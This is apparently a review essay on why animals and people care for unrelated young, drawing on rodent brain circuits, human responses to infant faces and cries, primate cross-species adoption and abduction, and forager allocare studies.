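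Virgins learn only part of what mothers do, even with a mother as a model. Lactating mice attack strange males that enter the nest area, but godmothers and other sensitised virgins did not, even when pups were present. Infant care and defence must so have partly separate causes. An animal that feeds, carries or warms a stranger's young may not take risks to protect it, and a study that measures only retrieval would miss this difference between care and defence.

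### From a pup's call to care or attack

Pup calls and airborne smells help an adult find a pup from a distance. At close range, the adult also relies on touch and on scents it can detect only by contact, mainly through the vomeronasal organ. Jamieson and Kohl cite a 1956 study in which depriving mother rats of one sense had little effect on their responses to pups, but depriving them of two or more had a strong effect. No single cue is indispensable, unlike the smell that a ewe uses to choose which lamb to nurse.

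Signals from these senses reach the amygdala and a connected region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), where they begin to affect whether the adult approaches or rejects the pup. Both regions connect to the medial preoptic area (MPOA). When researchers damaged the MPOA in female rats, the animals stopped retrieving and grooming pups and building nests, although they could still move and perceive normally. Stimulating the MPOA, or delivering oestradiol or prolactin to it, can produce maternal behaviour in virgin females and males.

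More precise experiments have identified the cells involved. In mice, killing MPOA neurons that contain galanin, a signalling molecule, reduces care, while activating them makes males less aggressive and leads both sexes to groom pups more. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* reports that exciting another type of preoptic neuron made virgin females retrieve pups sooner and crouch over them more, so these neurons could produce care without a prior pregnancy.

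Other neurons oppose care. In mice of both sexes, a group of neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) drives attacks on pups. These neurons and a group in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) that promotes care inhibit each other, so small changes in the balance between them could turn care into attack in the same animal. A further group, in the perifornical area of the hypothalamus, receives signals related to stress and promotes neglect and mild aggression. In male mice, weakly stimulating certain neurons in the amygdala led the animals to groom pups, but stimulating the same neurons more strongly could make them kill pups.

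Sensitisation shifts this balance. Repeated exposure to pups increases activity in the MPOA and weakens the pathways through which pups provoke aversion. It also makes the adult's other needs less likely to disrupt care. Hunger can make a virgin female mouse neglect or attack pups, because neurons that drive feeding inhibit the MPOA. But food deprivation did not make sensitised virgins attack. High doses of a stress-related hormone delivered to the brain could make virgin rats kill pups, but earlier experience with pups prevented this.

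Virgins may rely on the cortex to care for pups in a way that mothers do not. Glat and colleagues found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, changed more between the first and third days in virgins with pups than in foster mothers or in virgins given an object instead. Activating this region helped virgins acquire maternal behaviour and inhibiting it hindered them, but neither affected females that were already mothers. The researchers think the region helps an inexperienced female start caring for pups, and that she depends on it less afterwards.

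### How pups become rewarding

A virgin female stops avoiding pups because her aversion to them weakens, but she makes the effort to gather and tend them partly because they become rewarding. In experiments that Jamieson and Kohl review, female rats pressed a lever for access to pups, sometimes more often than for cocaine. Caring for a pup can therefore be worth the effort to the animal whether or not it has any reproductive benefit. This is one way adoption could be rewarding to the adopter, as Razik and colleagues suggested for vampire bats.

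In the usual explanation, the medial preoptic area acts on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which send signals to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Postpartum rats with depleted dopamine respond less to pups and retrieve them less. In inexperienced virgin mice, the dopamine neurons are most active when the female touches a pup, and this activity falls as she gets better at retrieving. When researchers briefly silenced the neurons during contact, the females later retrieved pups less well. The dopamine signal therefore seems to help virgins learn to retrieve pups, as it helps animals learn to obtain food.

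But reward cannot start the process by itself. A rat that avoids pups has little contact from which to learn, and pup distress calls can be unpleasant to virgin female mice. In Rosenblatt's experiment, the pups stayed in the cage even if the female avoided them, which gave her avoidance time to fade. A virgin female in the wild could leave, so the experiment shows that unrelated pups can bring out care but provides little evidence of how often they would do so outside a cage.

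The laboratory experiments also do not measure the cost in Hamilton's rule, because sensitised virgins have no litter of their own to neglect and the experimenters supply their food. If wild virgins rarely spend a week beside a stranger's litter, selection against the capacity for sensitisation would be weak, even if caring for the pups would reduce the virgins' own reproduction.

### A male mouse's response changes after mating

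Male mice with no experience of females often attack pups. *Parenting* notes that males of some species kill unfamiliar infants to gain a reproductive advantage. A male mouse's behavior toward pups changes after mating, roughly in time with the female's pregnancy of about three weeks. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of males killed pups they met one to four days after mating. Between 12 and 50 days after mating, 80 to 90 percent behaved parentally. Akst, in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch*, describes males as likely to kill pups unless they mated about three weeks earlier.

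This works even if the male does not recognise his own pups. If he mated three weeks ago, pups he finds nearby are much more likely to be his than pups he found earlier. In the first section's calculation, this is a rise in p, the share of infants that are the adult's own. Time since mating serves as a kin cue, and a male that responds to it will usually spare and help his own offspring. He will also care for strangers' pups if he meets them in the same period.

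*Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* describes an experiment in which researchers gave pups to virgin males of a common laboratory strain. About 39 percent of the males attacked the pups, and 56 percent ignored them. The researchers then housed the virgin males with females until three days after the females gave birth. They removed the mothers and litters, and six hours later put three unfamiliar, unrelated pups in each new father's cage. Every father retrieved pups, and none attacked them.

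This is some of the clearest evidence in rodents that care evolved for an animal's own young extends to unrelated young. But it does not isolate mating as the cause, because the fathers had also lived with a pregnant female and spent three days with newborns, which could have sensitised them. In other work, 39 percent of virgins attacked pups and 90 percent of recently mated males killed them. These figures don't establish that mating initially makes males more aggressive, because they come from different studies and strains of mice vary.

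Several experiments have changed males' behaviour towards pups without mating. Virgin males stop attacking pups, and many begin to care for them, when researchers destroy the vomeronasal organ or disable it genetically. Their brains must already be capable of care, which contact scents normally suppress. Ito and colleagues (2025) reduced male aggression towards pups by altering signals from the amygdala to the central MPOA. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes neurons in the nearby amygdalohippocampal area that also connect to the MPOA and that, when activated, increased infanticide even in fathers. Oxytocin neurons indirectly inhibit these cells, which may partly explain why attacks become less common as the birth approaches.

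Fatherhood does not make males parental in every rodent species. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* compared 15 rat fathers with 23 mouse fathers and found high levels of care in the mice but almost none in the rats. Male rats are still capable of care, since a week with pups can make them parental. *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking* reports both care and infanticide among virgin mandarin voles of each sex.

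### Striped mice raised alone and in groups

Living conditions, like mating, can affect whether a male attacks pups or cares for them. In *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour*, Rogers, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied African striped mice, a species in which some males groom pups and keep them warm while others ignore or kill them. Some males lived alone for about two months after weaning. Others lived with three or four males of about the same age, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Mice Are Doting Dads, While Others Ignore or Attack Their Offspring*. When the researchers gave them pups, the males raised alone tended to be more caring, and the males from denser groups more often tried to kill the pups. The team had expected isolation to make males aggressive, because growing up alone is stressful for most mice.

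The MPOA was more active in caring males, but its cell types were similar in both groups. The most notable difference was in *Agouti*, a gene better known for its effect on fur colour. It was more active in the MPOA of group-housed males, and the more active it was, the less the males cared for pups. To test whether *Agouti* affects behaviour, Rogers and colleagues used a virus to increase its activity in the MPOA. Males that had tolerated pups became less caring, and some became infanticidal.

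The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* reports that when the researchers moved aggressive males from groups into solitary housing, the males had lower *Agouti* activity and were more tolerant of pups after 16 days. An adult male's response to pups therefore depends partly on his recent social conditions. Hunger had no such effect, even though a related protein that makes animals eat suppresses maternal behaviour in other mice when food is scarce.

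The virus experiment shows that extra *Agouti* can reduce care, but it does not show that lower *Agouti* made the rehoused males tolerant. Moving to a separate cage changes many things at once, so showing that the gene was responsible would require lowering its activity in males that stayed in groups. Live Science's *Scientists find genetic 'switch' in mice* quotes Rogers as saying that added *Agouti* was enough to make some males kill pups, but that factors such as their current housing also had an influence. Calling the gene a switch, as several news reports do, makes its effect sound more uniform than it was.

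The neuroscientist Catherine Dulac, who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that male parenting is a default that some conditions repress. The study's results fit this description, as does the fact that male laboratory mice care for pups when they lose their vomeronasal sense. Unlike male laboratory mice, male striped mice that have never mated often care for pups if they have lived alone.

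The researchers suspect that competition and population density affect how much a male invests in young. Crowding may suppress care because a pup born among many males is less likely to belong to any one of them, which again lowers p. If so, *Agouti* activity would track a male's chance of being the father without his having to recognise his pups. Nobody has tested this idea, and living in a group may not reduce care in general. In dry regions, wild striped mice live in mixed-sex groups of up to 30, where both males and females help to care for young, as the zoologist Neville Pillay told The Transmitter. The laboratory groups consisted only of males of similar age, whose hostility may have been a response to rivals.

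### How unrelated the pups were

The experiments separate care from parenthood more completely than from kinship. Rosenblatt's females cared for pups from other mothers, and the striped mouse tests used unfamiliar pups. The godmothers in the study by Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, however, were sisters of the mothers they lived with. If they were full sisters, their relatedness to the pups was 0.25, the same as between a human aunt and niece. Kinship cannot be necessary, because the virgins with foster pups also became maternal. But the godmothers' faster response is not by itself evidence about care for strangers' pups. The experiment would be worth repeating with unrelated females.

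Inbreeding also makes the results from fathers harder to interpret. The fathers that retrieved unrelated pups belonged to the C57BL/6J strain, whose members are almost genetically identical. Pups of the same strain from another family would have carried nearly the same genes as a male's own offspring, so a male that recognised kin by comparing their smell with his own might have accepted them as relatives. But virgin males of that strain attacked or ignored pups, so genetic similarity alone does not produce care. Testing fathers with pups from a different strain would show whether it contributes. The problem is smaller for the rats and for the mice of Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, which came from outbred stocks.

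Laboratory animals may also be unusually tolerant of strangers' young. *Parenting* points out that breeders have selected laboratory mice for many traits and that they are less aggressive than other mice. A virgin female in the wild might take longer to sensitise than the three days it took in Glat and colleagues' study, or might attack the pups first.

### What may differ in primates

The MPOA's role is the finding most likely to apply to primates. Jamieson and Kohl cite work in which damage to this area also disrupted parental behaviour in marmosets, small monkeys that rear young cooperatively. They also report that in mice, some of the MPOA neurons active during parenting are active when an animal helps another adult. This overlap supports an old hypothesis that helping in general grew out of parental care. Under the leopard explanation for adoption at Taï, mutual aid among adults came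 first and then extended to orphans. The overlap does not show which came first in chimpanzees, but it makes it less obvious that mutual aid did.

The week of avoidance seen in rats may not apply to primates. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that some virgin female primates show maternal behaviour spontaneously, which makes virgin mice a closer comparison. But exposure to infants cannot work in an ape community as it does in a rat cage. Chimpanzees and bonobos live among infants all their lives, so nearly every adult has had far more exposure than Rosenblatt's rats. If exposure were enough, most adults would be ready to adopt any orphan. Usually, though, one adult adopts a particular orphan, often after having known it or its mother, so something more specific than rodent sensitisation must influence that choice.

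The idea of learning by observation extends more easily to apes and could help explain why Taï males cared for orphans, but so far the direct evidence for it comes from female mice.

There is less reason to extend the *Agouti* result to other species. Humans and other mammals have both the gene and the MPOA, but Rogers told Live Science that there is currently no evidence that the gene affects parental behaviour in this way outside striped mice. Catherine Peña, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American, in *Doting male mouse dads share a genetic signature, new study finds*, that the findings do not extend to human fathers. The timed change after mating is also a poor model for male apes. Porthos adopted Gia ten months after her mother died, and several other males at Taï adopted orphans they had not fathered, so a recent mating cannot have signalled to them that the orphan was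 theirs.

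## Infant features and distress as triggers, across families and species

Chimpanzees that adopt an orphan have often known it or its mother, and virgin rats need about a week with pups before they care for them. But people can want to pick up a baby they have never seen before. The two most likely triggers are the baby's appearance and its cries. Researchers can vary each using unfamiliar infants, which rules out kinship and shared history as explanations for the response. However, most of these experiments measure a wish to care or brain activity rather than care itself.

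### Large eyes and a round face

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain infant features, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, automatically trigger care in adults. *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages* lists them as big eyes, round cheeks, a bulging forehead, a little mouth and nose, a head that is large for the body, a chubby build and stubby limbs. Lorenz believed that they trigger instinctive acts such as taking a child into one's arms. According to *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, he based this on observing infants and took no measurements.

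In a later study, people rated the cuteness of infants in photographs, and researchers measured 14 features of each face. Infants with large eyes, large foreheads and short, narrow features tended to get the highest ratings. But real faces differ in many ways at once, so these ratings cannot show which differences mattered.

Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of infants to strengthen or weaken the baby schema, changing the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth. People rated infants with a stronger baby schema as cuter and reported a stronger desire to take care of them. In a brain-imaging study published the same year, the team showed altered faces to women who had never had children. A stronger baby schema produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps make pups rewarding to rats. The women were not related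 to the infants, so the response does not require parenthood or kinship.

Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, scanned 23 women without children. Infant faces activated several brain regions involved in reward, and this activity was related to how motivated the women said they were to care for infants. The researchers expected a nasal dose of oxytocin to strengthen the response, but the dose weakened it. This seems to conflict with the finding that oxytocin makes virgin mice more likely to retrieve pups. Oxytocin may act differently in people, or a weaker brain response may not mean a weaker wish to care.

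Infant faces may be no more rewarding than other pleasant faces. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions* also studied women without children, and found no more activity in the dopamine reward regions when they saw happy infants than when they saw happy adults. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of face may have been equally arousing. Glocker and colleagues compared more babyish infants with less babyish ones, so their result can be correct even if a smiling adult is just as rewarding.

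Infant faces also seem to prepare adults to act. *Pet Face*, a review of how people respond to infants and pets, describes activity in brain circuits that prepare voluntary movement. It also describes an experiment in which people did better on a task requiring careful hand movements after looking at cute images. This effect might help people handle babies gently. However, none of the infants in these studies needed anything, and people can report a strong wish to care without giving up any time or food.

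The baby schema is also a poor explanation for care that lasts many years, because adults judge children less cute as they grow older. A six-year-old still needs food and protection, so something else must keep the caregiver involved by then.

### How adults without children respond to cries

An infant's cry can signal distress to adults who are too far away to see the infant's face. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to compare how adults who were not parents responded to infant and adult cries. Their brain responses to the two sounds differed within 100 to 200 milliseconds in areas involved in hearing, emotion and movement, so adults do not need to be parents to tell them apart. The paper suggests that this may reflect a universal caregiving instinct. The results do not show that the difference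 leads to care, or that it is innate, since nearly every adult has heard babies cry.

*Music training and empathy positively impact adults' sensitivity to infant distress* summarises mixed results from studies that compare parents with non-parents. In one, the groups did not differ in how distressed they thought the infants were, how much empathic concern they felt or how strongly they intended to give care. Another found no difference in the movements that cries prompted. But mothers have reported more sympathy and alertness than other women, and parents have found crying less unpleasant and shown smaller changes in heart rate than non-parents. One brain-scanning study found stronger responses to crying in parents' amygdalae, but a more recent one did not.

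These results are compatible if becoming a parent affects how well adults tolerate crying more than whether it concerns them. An adult who finds the sound unbearable can stop hearing it by comforting the baby or leaving the room. Parents who find it less unpleasant may be more likely to stay, though ratings of recorded cries cannot test this. The same study's title also names musical training and empathy as influences, so differences among non-parents may matter as much as the difference between parents and non-parents.

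Compared with rats, then, people without children need little preparation to respond to a strange infant, though they may still need some experience. Most people have had years of contact with siblings, cousins and other people's babies before they take part in a study, whereas a virgin rat in Rosenblatt's experiment may never have met a pup as an adult.

### More concern for a puppy than for an adult

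Some animals recognise relatives by resemblance. If people's concern for strangers were a side effect of a similar mechanism, people should feel most concern for strangers who resemble them. Psychologists have also proposed, without reference to kinship, that similarity gives rise to empathy.

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and three colleagues tested this idea in *Similarity and Nurturance* (2005), a study he cites in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). They compared people's empathic concern for an adult, a child, a dog and a puppy in need. If similarity produced the concern, participants should have felt the most for the adult and the least for the two animals. Instead, they felt less concern for the adult than for any of the other three.

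Concern therefore does not require similarity, and in this study similarity did not outweigh whatever the other three had in common. Batson and colleagues propose a second source of concern, nurturance, which is a tendency to feel tenderness towards those who need looking after. The study does not rule out an effect of similarity, which might still increase concern when two people are equally dependent, for example when both are adults or both are children.

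The adult dog drew more concern than the adult human. Dependence could explain this, since dogs rely on people all their lives. But many domesticated animals also keep juvenile features as adults, so the baby schema could have contributed. Participants may also have assumed that an adult human could find help alone. Testing these explanations would require varying an animal's appearance separately from how much help it needs.

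Experiments with faces show that the appeal of infant features crosses species. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, altered pictures of human, dog and cat faces and found that the baby schema influenced where children aged three to six looked and how cute they found the faces. Few of these children can have looked after an infant. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* found that adaptation, in which seeing one face changes how the next appears, carries over between species when the faces vary in babyishness. People therefore probably use some of the same processes to judge babies and puppies. These responses fit the by-product explanation well, since helping puppies is not why natural selection favoured them.

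### Preston's account of rescuing strangers

The psychologist Stephanie Preston extends this reasoning to adults who rescue other adults. In her account, human altruism grew out of the mechanism that makes mammals retrieve and protect their young. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* starts from the brain system that leads even rodents without young to retrieve strangers' pups. Preston proposes that the human version of this system prompts people to run into burning buildings or enter icy water to save strangers.

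According to *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a paper from Preston's research group, the mechanism responds to those who resemble helpless infants in that they are vulnerable, distressed, and in need of immediate aid that the helper can provide. The account therefore predicts that people will not help everyone who suffers, and that a bystander who cannot swim will feel less of an urge to jump into a river than one who can. It also predicts weak responses to climate change and heart disease, which can seem distant even when they are urgent. The paper recommends that charities present attractive, vulnerable individuals along with concrete actions that would help them.

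Preston's conditions make the account more testable than a general claim that humans are kind. They also explain why people may do a great deal for one visible victim. But Preston calls the evidence preliminary, and the brain evidence is ambiguous because, by Preston's description, the circuits for offspring care largely overlap with those for motivation and reward in general. We would expect activity in these circuits when someone helps a stranger, whether the helping came from parental care or from any other motive strong enough to produce action. Batson names two such motives, concern for a group and commitment to moral principles such as fairness.

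Stress is another difficulty for the account, because Preston's group associates it with rapid helping in people, whereas in rodents it can lead to neglect of pups or attacks on them. These findings need not conflict, since a short alarm in a person who knows how to help is very different from the hormone doses that made virgin rats kill pups. But the account would still have to specify when stress leads an observer to help a victim and when it leads to neglect or attack.

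### Do primates prefer the young of other species?

In *Heterospecific social behavior in primates*, Grueter, Roncin and colleagues (2026) conclude that an infantile appearance is unlikely to be a main trigger of friendly behaviour between species. They analysed 427 social interactions between a primate and an animal of another species, drawn from published papers, a survey of researchers, and photographs and videos. In the 81 friendly interactions by adults where the recipient's age was known, 44 recipients were adults and 37 were infants or juveniles. Adult females chose adults in 25 of 34 cases (p = 0.009).

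This counts against a simple version of the baby-schema explanation, but it is weaker evidence about care. The two most common behaviours in the collection were play, with 139 records, and grooming, with 136, and adults are also suitable grooming partners. Grueter and colleagues also point out that mothers may keep their infants out of reach. A fair test would count how many infants and adults of the other species were within reach, and how often primates approached each.

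Excluding the females' cases leaves 47 interactions by adult males and adults of unrecorded sex. The recipient was immature in 28 and adult in 19. This difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.24), but there is no sign here that females are more attracted to other species' young. The result also doesn't refute Preston, because her account requires distress and immediate need as well as vulnerability, and a healthy infant playing near its mother is neither distressed nor in immediate need.

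The collection is more informative about what happens after a primate takes hold of an infant. In a case published in 1970, three female spider monkeys took turns carrying an infant howler monkey that they may have stolen. Each pulled it by the limbs to take it from the others, and one rested for half an hour with the infant pinned beneath her while it cried. It died soon after they left it on the ground. Neither the females' clear attraction to the infant nor its obvious distress led them to treat it gently.

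### A marmoset among capuchins

In the best-documented case of successful care across species, wild bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil raised a common marmoset. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* lists only one other adoption across genera, of a melon-headed whale calf by a bottlenose dolphin. Izar, Verderane and colleagues first saw the marmoset, Fortunata, in March 2004 (*Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys*, 2006). She was at most two months old and clinging to an adult female called Chiquinha, and nobody knows how she came to be with the capuchins.

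Chiquinha nursed and carried Fortunata until July, when another female, Dendê, took over. In January 2005, the researchers compared Fortunata with Piau, a capuchin they had first seen as a newborn on the same day they first saw her. They recorded what each was doing every 30 seconds during repeated ten-minute periods. Fortunata was clinging to a carrier in 30 of 470 records and Piau in 14 of 449, and overall the two received similar amounts of maternal care. Dendê fetched Fortunata when the group gave alarm calls or when Fortunata fell behind and called insistently. Other capuchins let her take scraps of the palm nuts they cracked, and juveniles played with her less forcefully than they could have.

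Fortunata was probably not much of a burden, because an adult marmoset weighs about 400 g, an adult capuchin weighs 3 to 4 kg, and people left food for the group every day. Marmosets are also almost independent at 9 to 12 weeks, so she needed milk for only a short time. Chiquinha gave birth on 16 January 2005. Izar and colleagues write that she conceived a few weeks before she stopped carrying Fortunata, but a capuchin pregnancy lasts 155 to 160 days, which puts conception in the second week of August 2004, after Dendê had taken over. Pregnancy therefore probably did not cause the change of caregiver. Nursing Fortunata could have delayed Chiquinha's pregnancy, but one birth is not enough evidence to tell.

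The capuchins did not meet all of Fortunata's needs. She could not leap as far as they could, and on one occasion they apparently left her alone for five hours. She once called for many minutes while the capuchins cracked nuts, but they showed no obvious response, possibly because capuchins, unlike marmosets, do not use calls to coordinate feeding with their young. She arrived at the feeding site alone on three days in late April 2005 and disappeared after 3 May, when she was almost adult.

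### Howler infants on Jicarón Island

White-faced capuchins on Jicarón Island, off Panama, also carried the young of another species, but these infants fared much worse. Goldsborough and colleagues described the behavior in *Rise and Spread of a Social Tradition of Interspecies Abduction* (2025). The team had set up motion-triggered cameras to study the capuchins' stone tool use. According to the Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers*, the cameras recorded five young males carrying at least 11 howler monkey infants over 15 months, for up to nine days at a time. The infants were all less than four weeks old. The researchers saw four dead and suspect that none survived.

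No camera recorded a capuchin taking a howler infant, but the researchers infer abduction because the infants gave the calls they make when separated from their mothers, and adult howlers called back from nearby trees. They first considered adoption, since Joker, the male who started the behaviour, carried four infants and did not treat them aggressively. Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists* reports that he seemed to embrace one tenderly. The males who took up the behaviour months later were more indifferent. They swatted and nipped the infants, and cracked food with stones while carrying them.

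Joker and his imitators may have had different motives. Goldsborough thinks that Joker's first abduction came from a misdirected urge to nurture, and that the others copied him. Meg Crofoot, who worked on the study, points to boredom, because the island has plenty of food and no predators. The males gained nothing obvious. They did not eat or play with the infants. Vernimmen (2025) reports in *These capuchins are abducting babies from howler monkeys* that other capuchins seemed to threaten carriers more often than they threatened other young males.

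| | Marmoset in Brazil | Howler infants on Jicarón |
|---|---|---|
| Age when first seen with capuchins | At most about 2 months | Under 4 weeks |
| Carriers | Two adult females in succession | Five young males |
| Milk | From the first female | None |
| Longest known time with capuchins | 14 months | 9 days |
| Outcome | Disappeared when almost adult | Four seen dead, probably no survivors |

### Why attraction did not keep the howlers alive

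Milk is the most important difference between the two cases. An infant howler under four weeks old cannot live without it, so no male could have saved one, however gentle he was. Males of other species have cared well for young that could eat solid food, as Fredy did when he cracked nuts for Victor at Taï. Females can also fail to keep an infant alive. The bonobo Chapman held an infant gently for a day, but she may have had no milk, and the infant died.

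The young males also did not change their behaviour as the infants weakened. In Smithsonian magazine's *Monkey-Nappers!* (2025), Goldsborough says that the infant howlers known to have died were carried until they were too weak to cling, and some for about a day after death. Some infants had tried to escape, but the males caught them again. The males' attraction to the infants led them to keep the infants close, which prevented the mothers from feeding them.

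Among capuchins, the same attraction usually does little harm. The primatologist Susan Perry told Vernimmen that young males often try to steal infants of their own species and seem extremely pleased when they succeed. When the infant gets hungry and cries, the male tends to abandon it, and its mother or another female relative is usually close enough to take it back. Katharine Jack, who also studies capuchins, told Popular Science that these episodes almost always last less than about 20 minutes. A male can therefore enjoy carrying an infant he can't feed, and because its mother will feed it, there would have been little selection for males to get better at noticing starvation. Perry also thinks that males gain future allies by befriending male infants, so the urge may have evolved partly for a benefit that a howler couldn't provide. The howler mothers called for their infants, but capuchins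 are willing to gang up on the much larger howlers, and no mother is known to have recovered her infant.

Many young primates take an interest in infants without caring for them. Gareta García and colleagues think this may explain why the young bonobo Curtis was the first to pick up Rose's infant. The marmoset survived because attraction led her to a female with milk, whose ordinary maternal behaviour happened to meet her needs. The marmoset could cling without support, as a capuchin infant does, and soon learned to feed herself.

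Calling one case "adoption" and the other "abduction" can make their origins seem more different than they were. In Defector's *Can a monkey have a pet*, Cyril Grueter says that researchers cannot be certain of an animal's intent, and that he sees such cases as lying on a continuum from care to harm. Chiquinha may have found Fortunata alone or taken her from her parents, as the young males on Jicarón apparently took the howlers.

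## Forager societies: who looks after other people's infants

Foragers are people who live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and researchers have recorded in detail who holds, feeds and watches their children. Infants in forager camps spend much of the day with other people but can go back to their mothers to nurse, unlike the howler infants on Jicarón Island. Many of the caregivers are unrelated to the child, but its parents remain responsible for it, so this is not adoption. Many people each provide a small amount of care, so each may lose very little by helping.

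### How much care comes from people other than the mother

*Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (Chaudhary, Page and colleagues, 2024) measured who was near 49 children under four, 30 of them Agta from the Philippines and 19 Mbendjele BaYaka from the Republic of Congo. Everyone in nine camps wore a small radio sensor for five to nine days, and each sensor logged any other within 3 m. Mothers accounted for only 22 percent of the Agta children's contacts and 21 percent of the BaYaka children's.

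A child can be near several people at once, so this does not mean that mothers were away for four-fifths of the day. In *Testing adaptive hypotheses of alloparenting in Agta foragers*, Page, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared the sensors with direct observation for five Agta children. The mother was within 3 m for 34 percent of the time according to the sensors and 37 percent according to observers.

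Relatives made up about 70 percent of the contacts with people other than the mother, including about 30 percent from siblings, and unrelated campmates made up the other 30 percent. Unrelated campmates therefore accounted for about 23 percent of all contacts, roughly the same share as the mother. Chaudhary and colleagues counted anyone with a relatedness below 0.125 as unrelated, so this group includes some distant cousins. They found that in other forager societies with data, unrelated people provided 30 to 40 percent of the care from people other than the mother.

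Other studies count only more active care. Kramer and Veile (2018), in *Infant allocare in traditional societies*, found that mothers among foragers and farmers provided an average of 57 percent of direct care, such as nursing, holding, carrying, feeding and grooming. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, followed 23 Baka children in Cameroon and 17 !Xun children in Namibia for more than 500 hours in total and noted in every 30-second interval whether the mother or anyone else held the child. The table combines their results with the sensor data and with figures that Kramer and Veile report.

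| Society | What researchers recorded | Children | Share from people other than the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agta, Philippines | Contacts within 3 m | 30 under 4 years | 78% |
| Mbendjele BaYaka, Republic of Congo | Contacts within 3 m | 19 under 4 years | 79% |
| Efe, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Care in general | Infants at 18 weeks | 60% |
| Aka, Central African Republic | Holding, in camp by day | 6 aged 1 to 4 months | About 50% |
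| Savanna Pumé, Venezuela | Direct care | 11 breastfeeding children | 49% |
| Baka, Cameroon | Holding | 23 under 5 years | About 47% |
| !Xun, Namibia | Holding | 17 under 5 years | About 36% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Holding | Under 4 years, in ten camps | 31% |
| !Kung, Kalahari | Physical contact | First 20 months | 20 to 25% |

The Baka and !Xun figures are approximate because an interval is counted twice if both the mother and someone else held the child. The rows are also hard to compare because the behaviours and ages differ, and age alone can make a large difference. *Lonely, stressed-out moms* reports that people other than the mother held Hadza newborns 85 percent of the time in the first days after birth, far above the 31 percent for the first four years.

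### Watching, holding, feeding and nursing

Most care from allomothers in Agta camps takes little effort. Page and colleagues recorded what allomothers did with 20 infants under two and 20 children aged two to five. In 64 percent of the records for infants, the allomother was only touching the infant or staying within 3 m of it. The allomother was talking to the infant in 21 percent, carrying it in 6 percent, and feeding or cleaning it in 3 percent. Carrying fell to less than 1 percent for the older children, who spent more time in playgroups.

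Watching a child can still help its mother, because someone nearby can step in while she works. *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women* tested this among the BaYaka. According to Chaudhary and colleagues' summary, nursing women foraged more efficiently when girls aged four to seven looked after their infants. Kramer and Veile estimate that with each 10 percent increase in help, a mother becomes 25 percent less likely to be giving direct care, which could save her about 165 kilocalories a day.

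Holding is more tiring, and unrelated people do some of it. Chaudhary and colleagues took their Hadza figure for unrelated caregivers from a study of who held young children. Page and colleagues note that closer relatives did more of the carrying in that study. Non-kin can still contribute a great deal as a group, even when each does less than a relative does, because a camp contains more non-kin than kin.

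Food given to a weaned child could have gone to the caregiver's own family. The sensors cannot detect gifts of food, but Chaudhary and colleagues cite studies of foragers in Africa, Asia and South America in which food from unrelated campmates helped support women who were bearing and raising children. Unrelated people may therefore help feed an infant without ever handling it.

Nursing is potentially the most burdensome form of care, since it uses milk that a woman's own infant may need. *Allomaternal nursing in humans* (2014) found that women nurse other women's infants in 93 percent of cultures with data. The practice is relatively common among the Aka and Efe but does not occur among the !Kung or Hadza. Tanaka and colleagues saw Baka infants aged one, two and six months suckle from a maternal aunt, maternal and paternal grandmothers, and the wife of a paternal grandfather's younger brother.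 Only the last was unrelated to the infant, and she had married into the family. The researchers counted any suckling, whether or not the infant got milk, so some of these women may have given only comfort.

### Why camps contain so many unrelated people

Agta and BaYaka couples may live with the husband's relatives or the wife's. If a woman brings her husband to her parents' camp, and his sister later joins them with her own husband, the sister and her husband are not related to the children of the woman's siblings. As more couples move this way, the average relatedness between households falls. An average Agta camp has seven households and just under 50 people, and families often move between camps. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, a child often has more than 20 unrelated campmates.

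Most unrelated campmates have little contact with any particular child. The average one accounted for only 1.8 percent of an Agta child's contacts with allomothers and 1.4 percent of a BaYaka child's, but the three most involved together accounted for about 20 percent. An explanation of care for non-kin therefore has to address these few caregivers, who are often near the child, more than the rest of the camp.

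Some of the unrelated carers may be in-laws. Chaudhary and colleagues counted aunts and uncles as relatives only if they were related to the child by descent, so an uncle's wife counted as unrelated. She passes on no copies of her own genes by looking after her husband's niece. But her children are the niece's cousins, so the niece's parents have a reason to help them in return. The figures do not separate in-laws from people with no family connection to the child.

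Relatives who are free to help can also be scarce. Agta grandmothers accounted for only 2 percent of young children's contacts with allomothers. In *Demography of grandmothering*, Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) found that these women had dependent children until they were 52 on average. After about 60, poor health and high mortality limited what they could do.

### What predicted care among the Agta

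Page and colleagues tested four explanations for why people care for other people's children: kin selection, reciprocity, practice for motherhood, and costly signalling, the idea that men look after children to show potential mates their quality. They counted contacts within 1.5 m between 85 children under 11 and 147 possible caregivers in six camps. They left out parents, which gave 1,701 pairs. Every caregiver was at least six years old and at least five years older than the child.

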